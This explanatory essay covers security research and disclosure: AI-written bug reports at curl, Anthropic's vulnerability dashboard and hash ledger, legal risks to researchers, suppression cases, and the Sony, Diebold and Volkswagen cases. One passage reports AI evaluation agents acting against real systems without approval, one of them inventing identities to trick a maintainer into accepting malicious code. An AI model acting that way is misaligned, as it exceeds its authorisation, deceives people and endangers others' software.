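Even a programme with fair terms needs somebody with time to read the reports. curl, a free data-transfer program used in billions of devices, paid bounties for several years. Until the end of 2024, more than 15% of the reports it received described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people used AI to write plausible reports of flaws that didn't exist. According to LWN, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026.

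The junk then stopped, but the number of reports kept rising. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities. Those figures imply at least six times as many real vulnerabilities a month as in 2025. The end of payment may not explain the better quality, because maintainers of more than 20 other projects told him they saw the same trend, and AI models had improved in the meantime. By mid-November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

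Industry totals are also rising. Trend Micro's *making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports a record 48,185 CVE labels in 2025 and nearly 50% more in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, projected 65,632 for the year, but VulnCheck's later count of more than 100,000 suggests that this was too low. SecurityBrief (2026) relays forecasters' view that people are finding and labelling flaws that would previously have gone unrecorded, and Trend Micro notes that the share rated critical has roughly halved, so the increase doesn't mean that software has become worse.

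Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November 2026 shows where reports accumulate for flaws that Claude models found in open-source software over the preceding year.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly by Anthropic | 3,225 |
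| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The largest loss comes before any maintainer sees a report. Anthropic says that human review limits the pace and that it holds many confirmed flaws it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. Maintainers had answered 71% of the reports they received and patched 12%. Some of the rest were recent, and some were duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the reported total fell in November because the company discovered that many findings it had sent maintainers repeated its own earlier ones.

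The firms' 94% confirmation rate is close to curl's experience, although curl accepted few of the reported findings as vulnerabilities. On 5 November an automated Anthropic email announced 45 vulnerabilities in curl. The maintainers accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. They said the remaining report had things backwards and proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, identified a real problem. The firms count a finding as real even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, while curl had recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability. *Policy Pulse* took an earlier batch, in which curl accepted one of five findings, as evidence of an 80% invalid rate "at scale". Five findings are too few to support that, and the larger batch suggests that most rejected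 reports are exaggerated rather than false.

Exaggerated reports still take time to read, and a project can't safely ignore them. An Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had also found what Stenberg called one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. *Policy Pulse* recommends that programmes require a working demonstration or a patch with each report. That would have stopped many of the junk reports of 2025, but Stenberg says AI now produces good demonstrations with "a prompt or two", so the rule would do little to reduce the current number of reports.

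A threat of publication is much less effective under these conditions, because it works on a vendor that could patch sooner but has chosen to do something else. One more flaw also causes little embarrassment when a product already has dozens of known flaws waiting to be fixed.

curl's own response has removed most of what a finder could threaten. From 26 October 2026 it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker, where anyone can read them before a fix exists. Only high and critical ones stay private, and over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below that level. Stenberg admits that attackers will get a slightly longer opportunity, but hopes that outsiders will help with the repairs.

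curl had already shown how little its users seemed to mind a slower response. In July 2026 it accepted no vulnerability reports at all. The body that oversees its CVE work warned that some critical flaws require an answer within 72 hours, and Stenberg replied that the body could assign labels itself in an emergency. It never had to. In Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he says that paying customers kept their support through the break, yet no other company bought a contract to get the same protection. When curl reopened, only seven reports came in the first week, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, and one was a real flaw. One quiet month at one project doesn't show that breaks are safe, and Stenberg said it was too early to know whether attackers had gained from it.

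Maintainers still face some pressure to fix vulnerabilities. Stenberg says curl can't ignore real ones because its reputation and support contracts depend on fixing them, and because another organisation will assign a CVE identifier if curl refuses. This last pressure exists even if the finder makes no threat, but a CVE identifier doesn't give the maintainers any more time.

### Proving a finding without revealing it

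A finder who waits months for a repair may later need to prove that she found the flaw first, which she can do with a hash commitment. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Anyone with the document can recompute the string, but nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string or write a different document that produces the same string.

Suppose Beale publishes the hash of her report on 4 March, which reveals nothing to burglars. If Norwick later credits somebody else with the discovery, she can publish the report, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. This proves that she had written it by 4 March, but not that she was first. To settle a dispute about duplicates, Norwick would also need to have published a hash of the earlier report when it arrived. If a report is very short, an attacker could hash likely guesses until one matched,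 so Beale should add some random text before hashing it.

For each flaw it finds, Anthropic hashes a file that names the project and gives the flaw's location, a description, the steps to reproduce it and a fingerprint of the demonstration program. It publishes the hashes in a ledger, which held 7,349 entries on 2 November. Each entry shows only the hash and a date until Anthropic notifies the maintainer, and then also shows the severity and status. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic reveals the project and normally the file itself.

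The hash doesn't prove that a flaw is real, because any text can be hashed. Somebody could also commit to many guesses and reveal only the correct ones, so it matters that Anthropic says it never removes a hash, even for a finding it withdraws. The ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash, so an outsider can rely only on the date when somebody independent saved a copy of the ledger.

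The ledger shows the public how many flaws are pending, but not whose software they affect. Unlike Project Zero's early announcements, it therefore puts no pressure on any particular maintainer until the disclosure window closes.

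## How the law deters and protects unauthorised research

A researcher who stays out of a bug bounty avoids its confidentiality terms, but she may still break a law at almost any step between taking a product apart and publishing a flaw in it. *A Researcher’s Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) covers anti-hacking, copyright and contract law separately, but one project can raise issues under all three. Liability under the anti-hacking laws usually depends on whether the owner agreed to the access, so a good motive helps less than one might expect.

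### What each law forbids

| Law | What it forbids | Research step that can trigger it | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), US, 1986 | Getting information from a computer without authorisation or from parts of it that are off limits; damaging it | Testing a system that somebody else runs | Federal prosecutors, and usually anyone who loses at least $5,000 |
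| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), section 1201, US, 1998 | Bypassing a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software; distributing tools for doing so | Breaking the encryption on a device's software | Anyone the breach injures; prosecutors if it was wilful and for profit |
| Computer Misuse Act, UK, 1990 | Knowingly gaining unauthorised access to programs or data; supplying tools for such offences | Trying a flaw on somebody else's system | Prosecutors |
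| Contract | Whatever the user agreed not to do | Testing or publishing after clicking "I agree" | The other party |
| Trade secrets | Obtaining a secret improperly, or revealing it in breach of a duty | Publishing something learned from an employer or under a confidentiality agreement | The secret's owner, and prosecutors in serious cases |
| Defamation | Publishing a false statement that damages a reputation | Announcing the flaw | The person or company named |

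Ruth Beale owns the door controller on her bench and can authorise her own access to it, so the CFAA poses little risk there. US trade-secret law also expressly allows reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to learn how it works. But if Norwick had encrypted the controller's software, Beale could violate section 1201 by breaking the encryption to read it, even though she owned the device. Congress included an exception for security testing, but its conditions were so vague that researchers later asked for a clearer one. If she had accepted a licence that banned reverse engineering, Norwick could also sue her for breach of contract.

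Anti-hacking laws would apply if Beale tried the same trick on a bank's doors. The CFAA covers practically every computer on the internet and doesn't define "without authorization". In Britain, the basic offence under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* carries up to two years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that a person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised, but not that they meant harm. Beale could therefore commit the offence even if she damaged nothing and told the bank the same afternoon.

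Researchers who publish their findings also risk being sued for defamation. Truth is a defence, but in England the person who published the finding has to prove that it is true. A working demonstration is good evidence, so researchers have another reason to write exploit code, even though vendors would like them to withhold it.

### Six attempts at suppression

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of record and technology companies, invited the public to break several methods of protecting music files. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues defeated most of them and turned down the prize, which came with a confidentiality agreement. In April 2001 an executive of the Recording Industry Association of America wrote to Felten that publishing the results could expose the team to action under the DMCA. The team withdrew its paper from a conference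 that month and then asked a court to confirm that it could publish. The association said it had never meant to sue, and the team presented the paper in August. The letter had delayed the paper by four months, and no court decided whether the threat had a legal basis.

In 2005, while working for Internet Security Systems, Michael Lynn found a way to run his own code on Cisco's routers, which direct much of the internet's traffic. His employer and Cisco cancelled his talk at the Black Hat conference in July, and Cisco had the pages cut out of the printed proceedings. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway, and both companies sued him the same day. He soon accepted a permanent order not to discuss the research further, but copies of his slides were already spreading online.

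The Boston transit authority used the CFAA to stop the students' talk in 2008. One judge granted an order, accepting that describing the flaw to an audience could count as sending harmful information to a computer. Ten days later another judge found that it probably didn't, and let the order lapse. By then the conference organisers had handed out the slides, and the authority had filed the students' confidential analysis in the public court record.

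Volkswagen was more successful, winning a temporary injunction from the High Court in London in June 2013 against a paper by researchers at Birmingham and at Radboud University in the Netherlands. They had worked out the secret cipher in a chip that stops a car from starting without the right key, and had told the chip's maker about nine months before they planned to publish. The researchers had extracted the cipher from a program sold to locksmiths, and the judge thought that whoever wrote the program had probably obtained the cipher improperly. The paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed, though criminals could have bought the same program throughout those two years.

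In 2026, two companies that sell ways to get into phones disputed the origin of an iPhone exploit. On 18 June, Paradigm Shift published the exploit, called usbliter8, for iPhones with either of two older Apple chips, and said it had coordinated the disclosure with Apple. According to the complaint quoted in 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade secrets* (2026), the engineer Mario Del Gaudio had worked on substantially the same exploit while placed with Magnet Forensics, whose tools unlock phones for the police. Paradigm Shift said its research was independent.

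On 21 July Judge Victoria Calvert ordered Paradigm Shift to delete the article and code. She found that Magnet would probably win its trade secrets and contract claims, according to *Policy Pulse*. Cult of Mac's *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* reports that she refused to let Magnet search the defendants' computers immediately, and noted that Del Gaudio might simply have remembered how the exploit worked. The flaw is in read-only code that Apple can't update, so deleting the article protected something Magnet wanted to keep selling without making any phone safer. An outsider who had never worked for Magnet would have been in a much better legal position.

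Microsoft tried to stop publication that year without going to court, as far as the public record shows. A researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse had released exploits for six unpatched Microsoft flaws, apparently after a quarrel over earlier reports. Attackers used at least three of them. Microsoft disabled the researcher's accounts on its reporting portal and on GitHub, the code-sharing site it owns, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash*. In a statement dated 27 May, *A shared responsibility* (2026), the company said its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity".

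Many researchers took this as a threat against anyone who publishes an unpatched flaw. On 1 June Microsoft replied that it did not intend to pursue people for conducting or publishing research, though it would still work with the police when someone broke the law and caused real harm. Nightmare Eclipse suggested that the company had already taken legal action. The releases continued. TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns* counted the tenth on 13 August, an exploit for Windows Defender, and Digital Trends' *Microsoft threatened legal action, and this researcher just dropped a new Windows bug anyway* notes that the May statement was still online. Kovacs (2026), in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*, reports that in September the researcher turned out to be Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of Microsoft Germany, and released another Defender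 exploit.

Suppression worked for two years in the Volkswagen case and for four months in Felten's. In both cases, the other side acted before the research was public, and the academics obeyed. Cisco and the Boston authority silenced the speakers, but the information still spread. Magnet got the official copy of usbliter8 removed, but anyone could have saved it during the five weeks it was online. Microsoft's warning didn't stop Naceri, and nobody can count the other researchers it may have discouraged.

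These cases are probably a poor guide to how often suppression works, since we know about them only because somebody published or went to court. A researcher who quietly drops a project leaves no public record. We know about Niels Ferguson's unpublished attack on Intel's video protection because he chose to talk about withholding it.

### What researchers say about legal risk

Park and Thomas (2026) looked for these less visible cases in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, a study for the USENIX Security conference. They interviewed 36 researchers who had faced legal risk in the United States or Britain, and eight lawyers and other professionals who support them. The researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. The interviews, held between November 2024 and January 2026, totalled 54 hours, according to *Above the Parapets*, a summary by disclose.io,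 a project that campaigns for legal protection for researchers.

In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), contract was by far the most frequently mentioned source of legal risk, followed by the CFAA, the DMCA, defamation, the Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Some terms of service heavily restrict both independent study of a system and publication of the results. Criminals will ignore such terms, so they mostly restrain people who intend to report what they find. Fraud law becomes a risk when researchers use false details, for example to open accounts that test how a website treats different people. Xiao and Sellars (2025) examine that risk in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*. They consider the older risks under the CFAA, the DMCA and terms of service better understood than before and in some respects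 considerably reduced.

The risks are ranked by how often people mentioned them, not by how much damage they did. A breach of contract can lead to a lawsuit or a closed account, while a CFAA conviction can lead to prison. The Computer Misuse Act may rank low partly because it matters mainly to people working in Britain.

Participants described abandoning projects, withholding results and avoiding whole fields. "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that," one said. Others carried on because they saw the work as a public service, and some felt a duty to report even flaws they had found by accident. Several said they had lost sleep, weight or jobs. According to *Above the Parapets*, more than one had been convicted and imprisoned before a court overturned the conviction.

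Some researchers kept collections of the flaws they found because they were afraid to report them. Three said people had offered them life-changing sums for these collections and their silence, and in some cases they couldn't tell who was making the offer. One didn't sell but admitted considering it, because the money could have moved a whole family to a safer neighbourhood. A law against hacking can therefore leave details of unrepaired flaws on a private person's computer, where they are easier to steal or buy than in the NSA's collection.

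Legal help made a large difference. One lawyer said that vendors often dropped a threat as soon as the researcher had a lawyer. University lawyers were less dependable, since their job is to protect the university, and people who had worked in both universities and industry generally felt safer in industry. Someone like Beale, without an employer's backing or money for a lawyer, might give in to a letter that a large company's researchers would ignore.

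Park and Thomas recommend that companies promise not to threaten good-faith researchers and provide a way to report flaws without accepting a contract. They also want police and prosecutors to put their policies on such research in writing, and governments to consider passing on reports on behalf of researchers who need protection.

The interviews are good evidence that legal risk stops some useful research, but they can't show how much. Park and Thomas chose people who had experienced legal risk, so the interviews don't show what share of all researchers ever face it. The accounts come from one side of each dispute, and readers can't check them because the participants are anonymous. *Above the Parapets* describes the stockpiling as "at scale", which 36 interviews can't establish. The sample may also miss people who left the field early or never started a risky project.

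In a pilot survey of security researchers and journalists reported in *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), half of the respondents had received at least one legal threat, and three-quarters had received a threat of some kind. People who had been threatened were probably more willing to answer, so the true shares may be lower.

### What the protections cover

Courts, prosecutors and legislatures have reduced some of these risks since 2021. The last two rows of the table are proposals.

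| Protection | Who is covered | Main conditions | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) | People accused of exceeding their access under the CFAA | They were entitled to reach the information, whatever they wanted it for | Breaking into a system; contract claims |
| US Justice Department charging policy (2022) | People whom federal prosecutors could charge under the CFAA | Good-faith research, done so as to avoid harm and mainly to improve security | State charges, private lawsuits and foreign law |
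| Section 1201 exemption (renewed 2024) | People who bypass software locks for research | A lawfully acquired device or the system owner's permission; good faith | Distributing bypass tools; every other law |
| Belgium (2022, revised 2024) | Anyone who looks for flaws in systems in Belgium | Quick reports to the organisation and the national cybersecurity agency; no more intrusion than necessary; no publication without the agency's consent | Publishing without consent; systems abroad |
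| Portugal (2025) | Anyone who looks for flaws in order to improve security | Immediate reporting; no profit beyond normal pay; no phishing, malware or disruption; prompt deletion of data | Any breach of the conditions; civil claims |
| Latvia (2026 draft) | People who test the essential services and other bodies that its cybersecurity law regulates | Only necessary steps; no disproportionate burden or danger to the system | Accidental harm; an unchanged criminal code |
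| UK (2026 proposal) | British nationals with chartered status, about 300 people | Personal scanning of internet-facing systems, stopping as soon as a flaw appears | Nearly everyone else; any test that confirms a flaw |

Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court decided that he had not exceeded his access under the CFAA, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. The ruling makes it much harder to treat a breach of a website's rules as a federal crime. The court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits. The ruling also would not help Beale, who had no right of access at the bank.

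Someone who wins under the CFAA can still be sued for breaching a site's terms of service. In 2022 hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, persuaded an appeals court that the CFAA probably didn't apply to it. Later that year it lost to LinkedIn on breach of contract. In August 2026 the same appeals court ruled on Perplexity's AI browser, which shops on Amazon for its users. The court found that the user, not the tool, was probably accessing Amazon's site, according to *Policy Pulse*, but it left Amazon's contract claims open. A researcher who directs an AI tool at someone else's system is therefore likely to be held responsible for what the tool does.

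The Justice Department's 2022 policy tells federal prosecutors to decline a CFAA case if the evidence shows good-faith security research. Leonard Bailey, who helped write it, said this August that the department had never been interested in prosecuting such research. If so, the policy reassured researchers more than it changed what prosecutors did. That reassurance is also weak, because the department can withdraw the policy and a defendant can't enforce it in court. Pisaniello and colleagues found that researchers worry about this kind of informal improvement.

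The section 1201 exemption has to pass a review by the US Copyright Office every three years, and the current one runs until October 2027. The petitioners for its renewal in 2026 were the security researchers Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, the vehicle suppliers' association MEMA, the researcher Michael Specter and the Software Freedom Conservancy. *Policy Pulse* predicted an easy renewal because nobody had yet objected. The office refused a separate exemption for AI research in 2024. The section 1201 exemption would allow Beale to break the encryption on her own controller, but it wouldn't clearly allow her to share the program she wrote to do it, which other researchers might need to check her work.

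Belgium's law goes further, since it lets outsiders test an organisation's live systems without asking it first. They must send a first notice within 24 hours of finding a flaw and a full report within 72 hours. In exchange, they need a public agency's consent to publish, even if the organisation ignores the report for 90 days, so they can no longer threaten to publish on their own. This is better than the bounty terms under which only the company can approve publication, because the agency has less reason than the vendor to hide a flaw. But publication still depends on officials being willing to embarrass an organisation, which will sometimes be part of the government.

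Portugal added a protection for security researchers to its cybercrime law in December 2025. The law lists banned techniques, which gives researchers more certainty than a general duty of care would. Few careful testers would need to use malware or cause a deliberate outage, both of which are banned. But the ban on phishing rules out any test of whether employees can be deceived, even though many real attacks begin that way.

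Under Latvia's draft, a researcher's protection depends mainly on what happens to the system. *Policy Pulse* points out that the legal text never mentions good faith, although the ministry's explanatory note does. A careful tester could lose protection because a fragile server crashed. The note also resolves doubts in the organisation's favour and forbids using a flaw to check how serious it is. But it also bars organisations from using programme terms to narrow a researcher's rights, which would weaken the confidentiality terms that bounty platforms rely on. Courts and prosecutors don't have to follow the note. In June, a month before the draft appeared, Latvian police opened criminal proceedings against the security expert Elvis Strazdiņš, who had publicly analysed a data breach at the state forestry company.

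The British proposal is the narrowest. A researcher couldn't confirm a flaw, measure its severity or use automated tools. Industry professionals told The Record that reports of unconfirmed flaws would be nearly worthless, because system owners usually want proof before they act. Senior staff also couldn't direct junior colleagues to run the tests, which is how many security firms work. *Policy Pulse* compares the roughly 300 people who would qualify with the 69,600 in the profession, or 0.4%. That figure makes the protection look a little narrower than it is, since many security professionals never test other people's systems. But it also leaves out students and hobbyists, who wouldn't be protected either.

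Campaigners have sought reform of the Computer Misuse Act since January 2020, according to Computer Weekly. A more modest proposal, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18*, came before a House of Commons committee in February 2026. It would have required the government to review within 12 months whether the law needed a defence for vulnerability research in the public interest. By early September, a House of Lords committee had not yet reached a similar amendment.

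These protections are aimed at prosecutors, but many of the threats come from companies. Almost none of the measures covers contract liability, the risk that Park and Thomas's participants raised most often. They also do little about trade-secret claims, as Paradigm Shift discovered.

### The case against wide immunity

Prosecutors have good reasons to resist a broad exemption. A defender watching an intrusion can't see the intruder's motives, and has to investigate and pay for the response even if the intruder turns out to be harmless. If claiming to do research were enough to avoid prosecution, thieves would claim it too; the Uber hackers collected their payment through a bug bounty. The Justice Department's policy states that a claim to be doing research is not a free pass, and that looking for flaws in order to extort the owners of the affected systems isn't good faith.

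Good intentions also don't prevent accidents, and AI tools make this objection stronger. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran cyber evaluations in which its agents acted against real systems without approval in 10 of 122 runs. According to *Policy Pulse*, one agent invented identities and tried to trick a volunteer maintainer into accepting malicious code. The attempt failed. If it had succeeded, a law based only on the tester's intentions could have excused the result, because the institute had meant no harm.

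Vendors worry more about publication. Microsoft argues that releasing exploit code for unpatched flaws is never justifiable, and the attacks that followed the Nightmare Eclipse releases show that it can cause harm. That position is too absolute, because publication may be the only way to warn users when a vendor refuses to act or attackers already have the exploit. But immunity for every publisher would also protect someone who releases exploits to hurt a former employer.

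These arguments justify limits on testing live systems, but not punishing people who take apart devices they own, where strangers' data and services are usually not at stake, or contracts that forbid true reports of a flaw. In its comments on the Latvian draft, *Policy Pulse* suggests a compromise for live systems, in which the law would protect researchers who act in good faith but treat harm to the system as evidence against them that they can rebut. A careful tester whose scan crashed an old server could then explain what happened, while someone who copied the whole customer database would find that much harder to explain.

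## Cases in which outside findings forced an organisation to act

Despite the legal risks, outsiders have sometimes forced organisations to act. The seven cases below are among the best known. They can show how outside pressure works but not how often it succeeds, because people remember the findings that led to action.

| Case | How the outsiders got access | What moved the organisation |
|---|---|---|
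| Sony BMG (2005) | A music CD on sale to the public | Publicity, followed by lawsuits and the FTC |
| US voting machines (2006–2007) | A machine from a private party, then a review ordered by California | The state's power to withdraw approval |
| Volkswagen (2014–2015) | Cars driven on public roads | Regulators who could block new models |
| Jeep Cherokee (2015) | A car the researchers bought | A magazine story, with a safety regulator in the background |
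| NSO Group (from 2016) | Phones of people targeted with its spyware | US trade restrictions and a lawsuit, with limited effect |
| Newag (from 2022) | Trains in a repair workshop | Nothing so far: it denies the findings |
| St. Jude Medical (2016) | Medical devices the researchers obtained | The US drug and device regulator |

None of these organisations had invited the outside research. The vendors in California's review did hand over their code, but they risked having their machines barred from use there if they refused.

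### Sony BMG's copy protection

In 2005 Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record label, sold CDs that installed copy-protection software on Windows computers. One of the programs, XCP, included a rootkit, software that hides files from a computer's owner and its operating system. Criminals could use it to hide their own programs too. Mark Russinovich, a Windows specialist, found the rootkit on his own machine while testing a rootkit detector. He described it in a blog post on 31 October, and Hettinga forwarded the post to a mailing list the same day (*Sony's "DRM" Rootkit*, 2005). Anyone with an affected disc and a Windows computer could repeat the test.

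The Finnish antivirus company F-Secure had already warned Sony BMG privately on 4 October, but according to *The Magnificence of the Disaster* (Mulligan and Perzanowski, 2007), the label took no visible action until Russinovich's post. FitzGerald (2005) told a security mailing list that he and some colleagues had also known for a week or so but were "honour bound" not to go public. At Princeton, Edward Felten and Alex Halderman were studying the discs too, but had to spend much of their time discussing possible liability under the DMCA with lawyers. Mulligan and Perzanowski were among those lawyers, so they saw the delay at first hand, but they also had a professional interest in changing the law.

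Sony BMG first played down the rootkit. "Most people, I think, don't even know what a rootkit is," one of its executives said on the radio. The company then offered a way to remove the software, but Russinovich complained in a follow-up post on Microsoft TechNet (2005) that it had told the press about this and not its customers. The web-based removal tool created a security hole as serious as the rootkit's.

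Publication did some harm. Within days, criminals were spreading a program that tried to use XCP to hide itself, though antivirus companies responded quickly. Publicity also hurt sales online, where buyers could see it. After customers posted warnings, an album by the band Van Zant fell from 887th to 1,392nd on Amazon's music chart in one day. Sales in ordinary shops barely changed.

In mid-November, about two weeks after the post, Sony BMG announced a recall of 4.7 million discs, about 2.6 million of them unsold. The recall cost roughly $6.5 million. The company never officially recalled the roughly 20 million discs that carried its other program, MediaMax, which had its own security flaws but no rootkit. It stopped making those discs that December.

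Customers and state attorneys general took legal action, and the FTC reached a settlement with Sony BMG in January 2007, more than a year after publicity had got the discs out of the shops. Under the terms in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2007), Sony BMG had to get consent before installing such software, provide a way to remove it, and pay customers up to $150 for damage caused by trying to remove XCP. The order was to last 20 years. According to the FTC's *CDs' Embedded Content Protection Software Posed Security Risks*, the company did not admit breaking the law.

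### Voting machines in California

In May 2006 a private party gave the Princeton researchers Feldman, Halderman and Felten an AccuVote-TS, a touchscreen voting machine made by Diebold. They studied it over the summer without the company's permission and published their results in September. *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting Machine* showed that someone alone with the machine for a minute could install software that moved votes from one candidate to another and altered the electronic records to match. The researchers' demonstration program could also spread to other machines on the memory cards that election workers used. That November, 385 counties with more than 10% of the country's registered voters used this machine or its successor.

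Diebold replied that the software was two generations old, that the researchers had ignored normal security procedures and that the machines were never connected to a network. In the Center for Information Technology Policy's *Refuting Diebold's Response*, the researchers answered that their paper dealt with those procedures and that the program needed no network. They had tested the newest version they could get. Officials had used that version in national elections, and Diebold had called it secure too.

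Diebold's objection about the software version had some merit. The researchers acknowledged in their paper that later software might have fixed some of the problems, though others came from the machine's design. But they said they couldn't check Diebold's newer products because the company was still trying to prevent outside studies, whereas a public official with the power to demand those products could check them.

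Debra Bowen, newly elected as California's secretary of state on a promise of election reform, announced a review of the state's voting systems at her inauguration on 8 January 2007. State law already required her to review the systems periodically and allowed her to withdraw approval from any she found unacceptable. The California Secretary of State's *Frequently Asked Questions About Secretary of State Debra Bowen's Top-To-Bottom Review* (2007) put the cost at about $1.8 million, with vendors paying half of the roughly $262,000 cost of reviewing each system. The reviewers received the source code but had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

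The Diebold equipment on the review list ran version 4.6.4 of the voting software, while the Princeton machine had run version 4.3.15, so the review could test the newer generation that Diebold had defended. The California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review* lists Feldman, Halderman and Eric Rescorla among its code reviewers. Rescorla had questioned in 2004 whether finding security holes was worthwhile.

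The testers compromised all three systems they examined, from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. According to the California Secretary of State's summary of the Diebold tests, they did not assume that counties took any protective measures, so the result doesn't show how easily someone could have changed a real election. Vendors also complained that the testers had code and manuals that the public couldn't get, though a dishonest insider might have the same manuals. In a news report reposted by robalini (2007), Sequoia added that nobody had ever successfully tampered with an electronic voting system in an actual election. This was weak reassurance, because a successful attack might leave no trace on the machines.

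Bowen announced her decisions on 3 August. According to Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use*, she limited the Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens to early voting and one machine per polling place for disabled voters, and required officials to hand-count every vote cast on them. Hart's touchscreens stayed in wider use with tighter security. She withdrew approval of the Los Angeles system made by a fourth vendor, ES&S, because the company had been late in supplying it. The California Secretary of State's *Conditional Approval of Election Systems and Software Inka Vote Plus* records that the system regained approval, with conditions, after a later review found serious flaws in it.

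The Princeton study was one of several causes. Government Technology's *California Secretary of State Bans TSX Touchscreen Voting Machines* reports that an earlier secretary of state, Kevin Shelley, had already banned one Diebold model. Voters had also sued over the machines in March 2006. Bowen's choice was easier than it might have been elsewhere because at least two-thirds of California's voters had used paper ballots in the previous election. The review's findings gave her legal grounds to act, but she had ordered the review herself.

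Customers grew cautious too. In August 2007 Diebold failed to sell its election business and said several large orders had been delayed until 2008 or later, according to ATM Marketplace's *Diebold to make elections subsidiary more independent, efforts to sell fail* (2007). The company blamed politics and pending federal legislation. California didn't withdraw approval from the last of the former Diebold systems until August 2019, according to the California Secretary of State's *Premier Election Solutions (formerly Diebold)*.

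### Volkswagen's emissions software

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned the tests that exposed Volkswagen's fraud because it wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could run cleanly, according to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the testing team. The ICCT wanted to measure diesel cars sold in the United States because emission limits were stricter there. It hired engineers at West Virginia University for about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

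In spring 2013 the engineers drove three cars around California with portable instruments measuring their exhaust. They didn't need Volkswagen's cooperation or its code. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, averaged at or below the limit, which showed that a diesel could meet it on the road. The ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* records that the team also tested two of the cars in a laboratory belonging to the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator. Other engineers could repeat both kinds of test.

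The team presented its results in San Diego in spring 2014, with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the audience. Much of the press missed them, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen's emissions testing defeat device in 2014*. The results showed that the cars polluted far more than they should, but not why, so Volkswagen could still blame a technical fault. In December 2014 it began a voluntary recall that was supposed to reduce emissions.

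CARB then tested repaired cars and found that the recall had achieved little. The two regulators told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the emissions. On 3 September 2015, nearly 16 months after the team submitted its final report, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to CARB that the cars contained a "defeat device". This software turned the pollution controls fully on when it recognised an official test and weakened them in normal driving.

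The EPA made the violation public on 18 September. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reports that the notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States. Volkswagen soon said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and its chief executive resigned within a week of the EPA's announcement. The EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations* lists the company's June 2016 agreement to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle claims over its smaller diesel engines. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to US criminal charges and pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine.

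Independent researchers also analysed the code, but only after Volkswagen had confessed, so their work played no part in obtaining the confession. Felix Domke, a German hacker, reverse-engineered the software from his own Volkswagen and presented the results in December 2015. In 2017 he and academics in Bochum and San Diego published an analysis of hundreds of versions of engine software. They showed how the code compared a car's movement with the official test, and found a different defeat device in a Fiat. This work let outsiders confirm what Volkswagen had admitted and gave regulators a way to look for similar code elsewhere.

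The cars still had to be repaired after Volkswagen's admission. California rejected the company's first repair plan for the smaller engines in January 2016, according to the EPA's *California Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan* (2016). The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* shows that regulators were still approving some repairs and rejecting others in 2017. The university's measurements were indispensable, but on their own they had led only to a recall that didn't work. Volkswagen confessed because regulators had the power to keep its new cars off the market.

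### The Jeep Cherokee

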